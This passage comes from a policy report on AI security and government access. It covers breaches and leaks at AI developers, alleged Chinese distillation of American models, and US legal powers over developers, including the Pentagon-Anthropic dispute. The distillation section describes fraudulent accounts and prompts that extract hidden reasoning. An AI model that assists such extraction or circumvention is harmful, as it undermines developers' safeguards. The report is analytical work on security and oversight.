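China could still have gained from a theft it did not order. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Programmes like this encourage people with foreign experience to come forward, so an intelligence service doesn't have to find and recruit them. The case mainly shows that one engineer with ordinary access could take a large developer's methods and keep them for a year and a half. It provides little evidence of what Chinese intelligence can do when it tries.

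### Break-ins and leaks at AI developers

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The hacker had not taken any information about customers or partners, and the executives believed, on the company's own judgement, that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

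In September 2026, security researchers used Claude, a competitor's model, to get into OpenAI employees' accounts and the company's internal code. They proposed a harmless change to the code to prove their access, then reported the flaws and received $6,500, as Uko (2026) reported in *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. A company's internal code may contain algorithmic insights, but access to some of it does not mean the researchers saw how OpenAI trains its models. An intelligence service that found the same flaws would have had a strong reason not to report them.

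A month later OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), several former employees were not surprised, and some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. A device in such a room could pick up plans, test results and negotiations with governments. The discovery alone does not show who planted it, since a competitor or a disgruntled employee might also want to listen.

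Anthropic's clearest case involved unauthorized use of a model. In April 2026 it limited the release of Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking ability. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private chat group got access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location, partly from information other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training services. Anthropic said the breach stayed within a supplier's systems and did not affect its own, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*.

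The group could run Mythos but did not have a copy of it. In two earlier leaks, unauthorised people did get copies of a model's weights. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its data centre. A developer that keeps every copy on its own servers avoids this risk, but faces it again if it supplies a model to run on a customer's machines.

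### Distillation by Chinese companies

A company can use distillation to copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The stronger model's weights never leave the developer's servers, and the two models can have different sizes and architectures. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) describes the technique as a cheap way to improve less capable models. The copy is incomplete because the weaker model mainly learns the skills needed to answer the questions the company asked.

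On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The agencies named six companies and said the campaigns had begun by late 2024. The table is based on accounts of the advisory in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

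| Company | American models it allegedly queried | Skills or data it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work and using software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, Gemini and GPT | Software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and multi-step tasks |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Written-out reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
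| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and reasoning |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies say the companies used fraudulent accounts, shared subscriptions and resellers that hid where requests came from. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Some companies also prompted models to write out reasoning that the developers normally hide, because a weaker model trained on that reasoning learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

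The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The volumes they cite, billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, are small next to a full training run. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Distillation at this scale can't replace a model's main training, but it could matter a great deal afterwards, when a developer uses a much smaller set of good examples to teach the model to reason or write software.

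The case against DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The agencies say that its campaign fed the training of V3 and R1, and that V3's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the American models it is accused of distilling existed. Answers from Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 could only have gone into later versions. The GPT-4 models are old enough to have been used for V3 and R1, and Microsoft's researchers observed people apparently linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security.

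China rejects the accusations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the country's progress came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Developers do commonly distil their own models, but that doesn't answer the charge that these companies used false accounts to get round a ban.

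The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of running them. SecureWorld points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. If the allegations are true, Chinese companies gained abilities that American developers had tried to withhold, and nobody had to get past the protections around the weights.

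Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models might not keep their abilities as developers got better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory recommends giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. Developers that do this will sometimes give worse answers to honest customers who just ask a lot of questions.

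### State intrusions at large technology companies

States have broken into companies that had much larger security teams than a young AI developer has. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The New York Times later reported that the hackers had taken the source code of the system that controlled access to Google's services. According to the Washington Post, they also reached a database of US court orders for surveillance, which could have shown China which of its agents the United States was watching. Google noticed the intrusion only in December 2009, perhaps six months after it began.

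In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They got in with a stolen digital key that Microsoft used to prove users' identities. The State Department noticed first and told Microsoft. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. In a separate operation that began in late 2023, Russian intelligence read the email of senior Microsoft executives and later accessed some of the company's source code. Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud supplier at the time, but the published findings do not mention theft of OpenAI's models.

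The Google and Microsoft cases are strong evidence that a capable state can get into a well-defended company and take code and correspondence. They are weaker evidence that it could steal model weights, because a frontier model takes up terabytes and a developer can limit how much data leaves its servers. A digital key takes up only a few kilobytes, and an email archive perhaps a few gigabytes.

Home governments have also covertly collected data from technology companies. In October 2013 the Washington Post revealed, from documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart were intercepting traffic between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. They tapped the companies' private links outside the United States, where different legal rules applied. According to one document, this produced more than 181 million new records in 30 days. Google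 had assumed that its private links were safe and had not encrypted everything sent over them. It sped up its encryption work as a result.

The NSA secretly collected data from Google even though it already obtained data from the company through legal orders. This weakens the argument that a home government has no need to spy on companies that cooperate. Harris and Harris's statement that US agencies do not spy on American companies also needs qualifying. But the agencies wanted the communications of Google's users, and the documents do not show them looking for the company's trade secrets. The same kind of interception could pick up an AI developer's plans or methods if they crossed an unencrypted link.

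### Why the absence of a known theft proves little

The lack of a known theft is stronger evidence that none has happened if a theft would probably have come to light. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of any report should lower that estimate to about 17%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

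The known cases give some idea of how long thefts and intrusions can go unnoticed and how they come to light.

| Case | Time before discovery | Who discovered or revealed it | Was a state behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Perhaps six months | Google | Probably China |
| Google's private links, until 2013 | Unknown | Edward Snowden | The United States and Britain |
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | About 19 months | Google, after his appearance in Beijing | Not proved |
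| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Unknown to the public | OpenAI, then the New York Times 15 months after staff learned | OpenAI believed not |
| Microsoft's customers, 2023 | About a month for the email; unknown for the key | The State Department | China |
| Microsoft's executives, 2023–24 | About seven weeks | Microsoft | Russia |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Up to three weeks | Bloomberg reported it | No sign of one |

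These times are probably shorter than typical, because the table omits thefts that nobody has discovered. The cases also overrepresent careless thieves. Ding spoke at a public conference under his own name, and the judge thought his theft feeble, yet Google took 19 months to discover it. A trained agent who stayed in the job and never appeared in Beijing might have gone undetected for much longer.

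This supports the view that states have stolen more than the public knows, but the argument is easy to take too far. After the unauthorised use of Mythos, David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group could get in, the model had "already been breached by China". Harris and Harris reason similarly. A weakness makes theft more likely, but the attacker must also notice it, want the secret and act in time. If people take both the discovery of thefts and the absence of any as proof of penetration, no evidence could count against their claim.

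The distillation campaigns are a small piece of evidence that the weights have not been stolen. A company that had Claude's weights could run the model on its own chips, generate as many answers as it liked and see all its hidden reasoning. It would have little reason to buy answers through resellers and fraudulent accounts. If the US agencies are right about the campaigns, the six companies probably did not have the weights of the models they queried. But a Chinese intelligence service might hold copies that it doesn't share, or the companies might have the weights but lack the chips to run the models at scale.

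Governments and companies also choose what to disclose. An agency has a reason to keep quiet about a theft, because revealing it may expose how the agency found out. When it does speak, it may want to justify sanctions or export controls. The Justice Department announced in January that Ding had acted for the benefit of China, which the judge later found unproved. The distillation advisory came shortly before planned talks between the American and Chinese presidents. Companies have reasons to hide a breach from customers and investors. They also have reasons to publicise distillation, since calling a competitor's progress theft may bring government help against that competitor.

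### What the gap between Chinese and American models implies

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese companies' models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If Chinese companies regularly stole American weights and released the results, the gap should be close to zero. The estimate is therefore evidence against regular theft and release, but it does not rule out a secret copy that only the Chinese state uses.

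The gap is weaker evidence about insights. If a Chinese company knew every method its American competitors used but had only a third of their computing power, in line with Aschenbrenner's guess about the effect of export controls, it would still lag behind. Without more chips, it would have to wait for better methods to make up the difference. That would take about 13 months at the rate in the RAND study, where the necessary computing power halves every eight months, or about six months at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year. Adding chips would shorten both waits.

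A gap of about seven months is therefore consistent with a complete leak of insights combined with a shortage of chips. It is also consistent with no theft at all, if Chinese researchers develop most methods themselves, read what others publish and use distillation for the rest. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need evidence about particular methods, such as an unpublished technique that appeared in a Chinese company's code with the same arbitrary settings or mistakes. The slightly altered methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting at SL4 would serve this purpose.

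### Weights, insights and plans

The public record modestly supports the view that developers can keep states from stealing model weights. No theft by a state has been confirmed, the known leaks came from copies that developers had shared, and Chinese companies have behaved as if they could only query American models from outside. The support is modest because no leading developer claims it could withstand a state that targets it, and states may not yet have tried their hardest.

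Known cases suggest that a determined state could steal technical insights from AI companies. An engineer took thousands of pages from Google, a hacker read technical discussions at OpenAI, and researchers gained access to OpenAI's internal code. None of them is known to have had a state's resources. An intelligence agency should be able to do at least as well, though obtaining everything and keeping up as methods changed would be harder.

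Plans and information about unreleased models are the most exposed secrets. States have read Microsoft executives' email, someone planted a recorder at OpenAI, and Anthropic left thousands of unpublished files where anyone could open them.

Better disclosure could make these judgements firmer. Developers could report every serious breach to an independent body, including when the intruder got in, when the breach was discovered, what was taken and what evidence there is about who did it. The body could publish the totals after perhaps two years, when most of the details would have lost their value. The Cyber Safety Review Board did similar work when it reviewed a breach at Microsoft, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

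Breach reports would still leave out thefts that nobody noticed. To estimate how many there are, developers could hire testers to steal decoy files the size of a real model, without warning the security staff. If the staff noticed 18 of 20 successful thefts, the absence of reported weight thefts would be fairly good evidence that few had happened, at least by attackers no better than the testers, but it would be very weak evidence if the staff noticed only two.

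## What US law lets the government demand from an AI developer

Several laws let the US government order an American AI developer to hand something over, so it may not need to steal it. But Congress wrote most of these laws with papers, factories and raw materials in mind. The table lists the main powers, from narrowest to broadest. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Surveillance orders, which reach communications, follow separate rules.

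| Power | Who decides | What it reaches | How a company can resist | Likely access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Prosecutors working with a grand jury, or an agency | Records and testimony relevant to an investigation | Ask a court to cancel or narrow it | Knowledge |
| Business inspection | An agency, plus a judge if the owner refuses entry | Premises and records covered by a regulatory law | Insist on a warrant | Knowledge |
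| Search warrant | A judge | Evidence of a crime | Challenge it afterwards | Possession, but only as evidence |
| DPA demand for information | The president, or an agency acting for him | Reports, records, premises and property | Challenge it in court | Knowledge |
| DPA production order | The president, or an agency acting for him | Goods and services | Reject it on limited grounds, or sue | Use, perhaps possession |

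### Subpoenas, inspections and warrants

A subpoena orders a company to produce records or testimony. In July 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI a similar 20-page demand for information about how it trained its models and assessed their risks. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency needs to show only that it has authority for the inquiry, that its demand is reasonably specific and that the records are relevant. A company can't refuse just because the records contain trade secrets, though a judge can limit who sees them.

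An agency has to go to court to enforce its subpoena, so a company can refuse and argue its case there. The company's best argument is that the demand isn't relevant to the investigation. An investigation of misleading advertising might justify a demand for test results, but probably not for a copy of the model's weights.

Inspectors face a different limit, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector tried to enter the working area of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, and the inspector had none. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment entitled Barlow to insist on one. An agency can get this kind of warrant more easily than a criminal one, because it can show that it chose the business under a reasonable general plan instead of showing evidence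 of wrongdoing.

The Supreme Court makes an exception to the warrant rule for industries with a long history of close supervision, such as liquor and firearms sales. In 2015 it counted only four such industries and declined to add hotels. AI developers would not fit this exception well, since no federal agency has ever licensed them. There is also no federal law that specifically gives inspectors a right to enter a developer's offices and examine its models, so Congress would probably have to pass one before the warrant rule mattered much.

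A search warrant lets officers take evidence themselves. A judge must find probable cause that the place holds evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what officers may take. The developer doesn't have to be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper for photographs of people who had attacked officers. If the FBI suspected that someone had used an unreleased model to hack a power company, it might be able to copy the weights as evidence. But the warrant wouldn't authorize intelligence agencies to use the model in their own work.

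### Demanding information for national defence

Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government demand information without suspecting anyone of a crime. It can require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect records, premises and property when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Administering the Act includes studying whether US industry can meet defence needs. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials must keep the information secret unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

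President Biden used this power in an executive order of October 2023. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required companies to run specific tests or report particular abilities. A company could therefore comply and still leave officials unaware of an ability it hadn't looked for.

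President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the DPA supported it. The power remains, so a president could restore the reporting requirement without a new law. It depended on how much computing a company used to train a model, not on whether the company planned to release it, so a similar order could cover in-house models that the June 2026 order misses.

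### Directing production

Title I of the DPA is stronger because the president can use it to make a company supply things. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains its reach in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). The government routinely puts its own orders, including those for software, ahead of other customers'. It can also force a company to accept a contract, or allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president chooses. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper.

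What the government can demand depends largely on whether the company already supplies it. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Some agencies believe they can compel a company to make new products. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, objects that if Congress meant to allow this, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws.

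Suppose the government wants a model that a company already sells, but without its usage restrictions. Officials can argue that the weights are the same and only the contract differs. The company can reply that the restrictions are part of its service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government. This concession is somewhat more credible because he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

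An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI relied on a law that only fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would have a better case under the DPA. But a developer could argue that training a model is expression and that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* quotes one specialist as saying that either demand would be "without precedent" under the Act.

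A demand for the weights falls somewhere between these cases. The DPA's definition of materials includes technical information needed to use a product, and some developers already supply copies of models to run on government or contractors' machines. Officials could argue that they were ordering one more copy. The company could reply that it has never sold a copy the government may keep and alter. Its position is stronger for an unreleased model, since it supplies that model to nobody.

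The president may also have to show a shortage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise seriously disrupt the civilian market. That test suits a material like copper better than software, because a company can copy a model without taking it away from other customers. Computing power is scarce, however, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could claim so much of it for its own AI project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Companies would still keep the weights of their existing models. It is uncertain whether courts would allow the government to claim that much computing power.

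A company that receives such an order would most likely comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Refusing outright would expose it to criminal penalties. Rozenshtein points out that the government may not need to win, because a credible threat alone can change a company's mind.

The power may also lapse or shrink. The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) sets most of the DPA to expire on 11 December 2026, the same day as the stopgap funding law signed in September, whose end date is reported in GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. When the Act last lapsed, in late 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that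 would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. Under that bill, a president who wanted a reluctant company's model would first have to declare an emergency.

### What trade-secret law protects

Trade-secret law limits what officials can do with a secret more than it limits their ability to get it. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The company can't sue under that Act, but it can ask a court to block an unlawful disclosure. A separate law lets companies sue over trade-secret theft, but it exempts lawful government activity.

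The Constitution may also require the government to pay for trade secrets it takes, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that they can be property. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research data to sell its products, and the agency used the data to assess competitors' applications. Whether the government owed compensation depended on what it had promised. The law guaranteed confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so using data submitted in those years in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. Using data submitted after 1978 was not a taking, because by then Monsanto knew how the agency would use it and accepted this in return for permission to sell.

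A developer that shares a model under a written promise of secrecy therefore has a better claim than one that shares it without conditions. Congress might try to weaken such claims by making disclosure a condition of selling AI. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary goods, in that case raisins, is not a special government benefit that people must give up their property to receive.

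In *Monsanto*, the Court would not stop the agency from using the company's data as long as the company could claim compensation afterwards. Compensation for a frontier model could be enormous if rivals obtained it, because the secret would lose most of its value. If the government kept its copy secure and used it only for defence, the developer's loss would be smaller and harder to measure, perhaps little more than a lost licence fee.

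### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already using Claude when it fell out with Anthropic over the conditions of use. The military had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That July, Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn, the Pentagon asked it to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

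Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare autonomously, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would have a veto over the military. His under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Security Management's *Anthropic Refusal* reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about who should decide how the military uses Claude.

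At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its model as essential.

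On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 covers the Pentagon's purchases for national security systems, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act can apply across the government. Lawfare knew of only one earlier public use of either law.

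The evidence in the California case went against Michael's memo, which argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. To change it, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

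On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252, which Congress wrote to stop sabotage by adversaries. She also noted that officials were still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. MeriTalk reported that her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers.

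A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation after weighing possible financial harm to one company against court interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

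The rulings can coexist because they concern different laws, as the government argued, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it has lost in California over the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The courts still disagree about how readily a judge should accept the government's claim of danger.

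On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still pending in November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

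The pressure failed as a way of getting access. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon began removing a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". Neither designation could force Anthropic to hand anything over, but Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Another developer asked to share an unreleased model might decide that refusing would cost too much.

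### State disclosure laws

California and New York have gone further than Congress in requiring AI companies to disclose risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

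New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Both laws cover dangers and safety practices, but neither gives officials the right to run a model or obtain its weights.

Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. California also exempts the incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal models from its open-records law. But state officials can pass incident reports to the federal government, which may then learn of a problem that a company reported only to California. An algorithmic breakthrough that created no obvious danger could go unreported under either law.

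Employees can fill some of the gaps. If staff who work on serious safety risks tell state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, SB 53 bars their company from punishing them. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A general New York law protects workers who report dangers to public health or safety. Federal law lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. None of these laws clearly protects an engineer who tells an official about an impressive new model simply because the government would want to know.

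### Whether the government could take a model

The government could almost certainly force a developer to reveal that it had an unreleased model and to describe what the model could do in tests. It has a reasonable case for forcing a developer to let it use a model already on sale. Its case for taking the weights of an unreleased model is much weaker, because no law clearly authorises it.

Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president can't simply requisition property without such a law. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even to keep the army supplied during the Korean War.

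The government still has one seizure power, under section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act. The president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and if a company refuses, the government can take over its plant and run it, with compensation. The section dates from 1948, so a court would have to decide whether model weights are "articles or materials" and whether a data centre is a plant. The government would also have to show that Congress had authorised buying the model for the military alone, which would be difficult for a general-purpose system.

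Courts have not settled several other points:

- **Unreleased models.** A ruling on a DPA order for one would show whether a company can reject it as an item it doesn't supply, and whether the Commerce Department can override that objection.
- **Compulsory testing.** If a developer refused to let officials test a model under Title VII, a court would have to decide whether inspecting "property" includes running it, and whether officials need a warrant.
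- **Forced retraining.** A developer's First Amendment challenge would show whether choices made in training count as protected expression.
- **Compensation for a secret copy.** A claim for payment would show whether the government takes property when it keeps and uses the weights but lets no competitor see them.

The most useful ruling would be an appeals court decision on whether Title I covers a model that its maker has never sold. If such a model is covered, the government could probably get the weights and argue about the price later. Otherwise, it would have to persuade the company or get a new law from Congress. A rehearing of the Anthropic case would settle only how harshly the government may treat a supplier that refuses.

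A developer that handed over its model weights under a government order and won its case a year later might get the copy back, but officials would already know what the model could do. The developer's best chance of keeping the secret would be to persuade a judge to suspend the order before it delivered anything.

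## The legal limits on intelligence collection

A developer that receives a subpoena or an order knows what officials want and can challenge the demand in court. It can't challenge covert collection it doesn't know about, so US law tries to limit the spying itself. The rules depend mainly on who and where the target is, and they protect an American developer from US agencies much more than they protect a Chinese one.

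### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers secret searches as well as open inspections. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents recorded a man's calls with a microphone attached to the outside of a phone booth. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search even though no agent entered the booth, because the man could reasonably expect privacy there. By the same reasoning, agents would normally need a warrant to bug a developer's meeting room or copy files from its servers.

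Less intrusive methods may not count as searches. In the 1970s the chemical company Dow refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan a second time. Instead of asking a judge for a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the plant with a precision mapping camera at heights down to 1,200 feet. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held five to four that the photography was not a search, because the aircraft was in public airspace and the plant's outdoor areas were open to view from above.

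Dow had pointed out that trade-secret law would stop a competitor from taking such photographs. The Court answered that the rules of fair competition do not determine what counts as a search. It said that devices that penetrate walls to record discussions of trade secrets would raise far more serious questions. It also suggested that the government might need a warrant to use satellites and other equipment unavailable to the public, but private companies now sell detailed satellite images.

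Photographing a data centre's cooling equipment from above is probably lawful without a warrant. The law is less certain on measuring the data centre's heat. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by pointing a thermal camera at it, but the ruling relied heavily on the special privacy of the home.

The Fourth Amendment gives foreigners abroad little or no protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that it did not apply when US agents searched a Mexican man's homes in Mexico. A Chinese developer could expect the same ruling if US agents searched its offices in Hangzhou.

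### Individual orders under the 1978 Act

In 1972 the Supreme Court required warrants for wiretaps on domestic groups that the government considered dangerous, but it declined to say what rule applied to foreign powers and their agents. Congress filled much of that gap in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), after a Senate inquiry found that agencies had spied on Americans because of their political views.

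The Act created a secret court of federal judges. To get an ordinary FISA order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone, account or place it wants to monitor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). A citizen or permanent resident counts as an agent only for conduct such as knowingly spying or preparing acts of terrorism for a foreign power. The test for other foreigners is looser.

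The government must also be looking for foreign intelligence, such as information about a foreign power or a threat from one. It can seek an order against an engineer suspected of passing model weights to China, but not against an engineer just because their employer has built something of interest. Surveillance of a suspected spy would still pick up technical conversations with colleagues. The agencies must follow court-approved procedures that restrict how they keep and share information about Americans, but their staff would still know what they had learned.

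### Spying abroad and the CIA at home

Most intelligence collection outside the United States falls under Executive Order 12333 rather than FISA. President Reagan signed the order in 1981, and no court approves operations under it. The NSA appears to have relied on it to tap Google's private links.

The order restricts what agencies may do to US persons. These are citizens, permanent residents and, in general, companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls the company. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore count as US persons. Under the Pentagon's rules, a foreign subsidiary does not, even if an American company owns all of it, so a laboratory that an American developer runs through a Swiss company has less protection than the developer's head office.

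Two of the order's provisions matter especially to a developer. The first bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. A developer's research in California would normally count as domestic activity. The second restricts undisclosed participation in American organisations, so an agency would need special authorisation to place an officer in a developer's research team under a false identity.

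The CIA faces further limits at home. The National Security Act of 1947 gives it no police or subpoena powers and no internal security role. Order 12333 bars it from electronic surveillance inside the country, except for purposes such as testing equipment, and leaves most physical searches to the FBI. But the CIA may talk to Americans who are willing to help. It could ask an engineer what she saw on a visit to a Chinese laboratory, though she could decline to answer.

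These provisions are weaker than a law because a president can change them without Congress. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion holding that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it, and does not have to issue a new one. An agency could then be following the rules as the president sees them even though the published order is different.

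### How Section 702 works

By the 2000s many foreign targets were using American email and internet services, as the House Intelligence Committee (2023) explained. Their messages passed through the United States, so the government often needed a separate court order for a target who had never been there. In 2008 Congress removed that requirement for foreigners abroad by adding Section 702 to FISA.

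The process has two stages:

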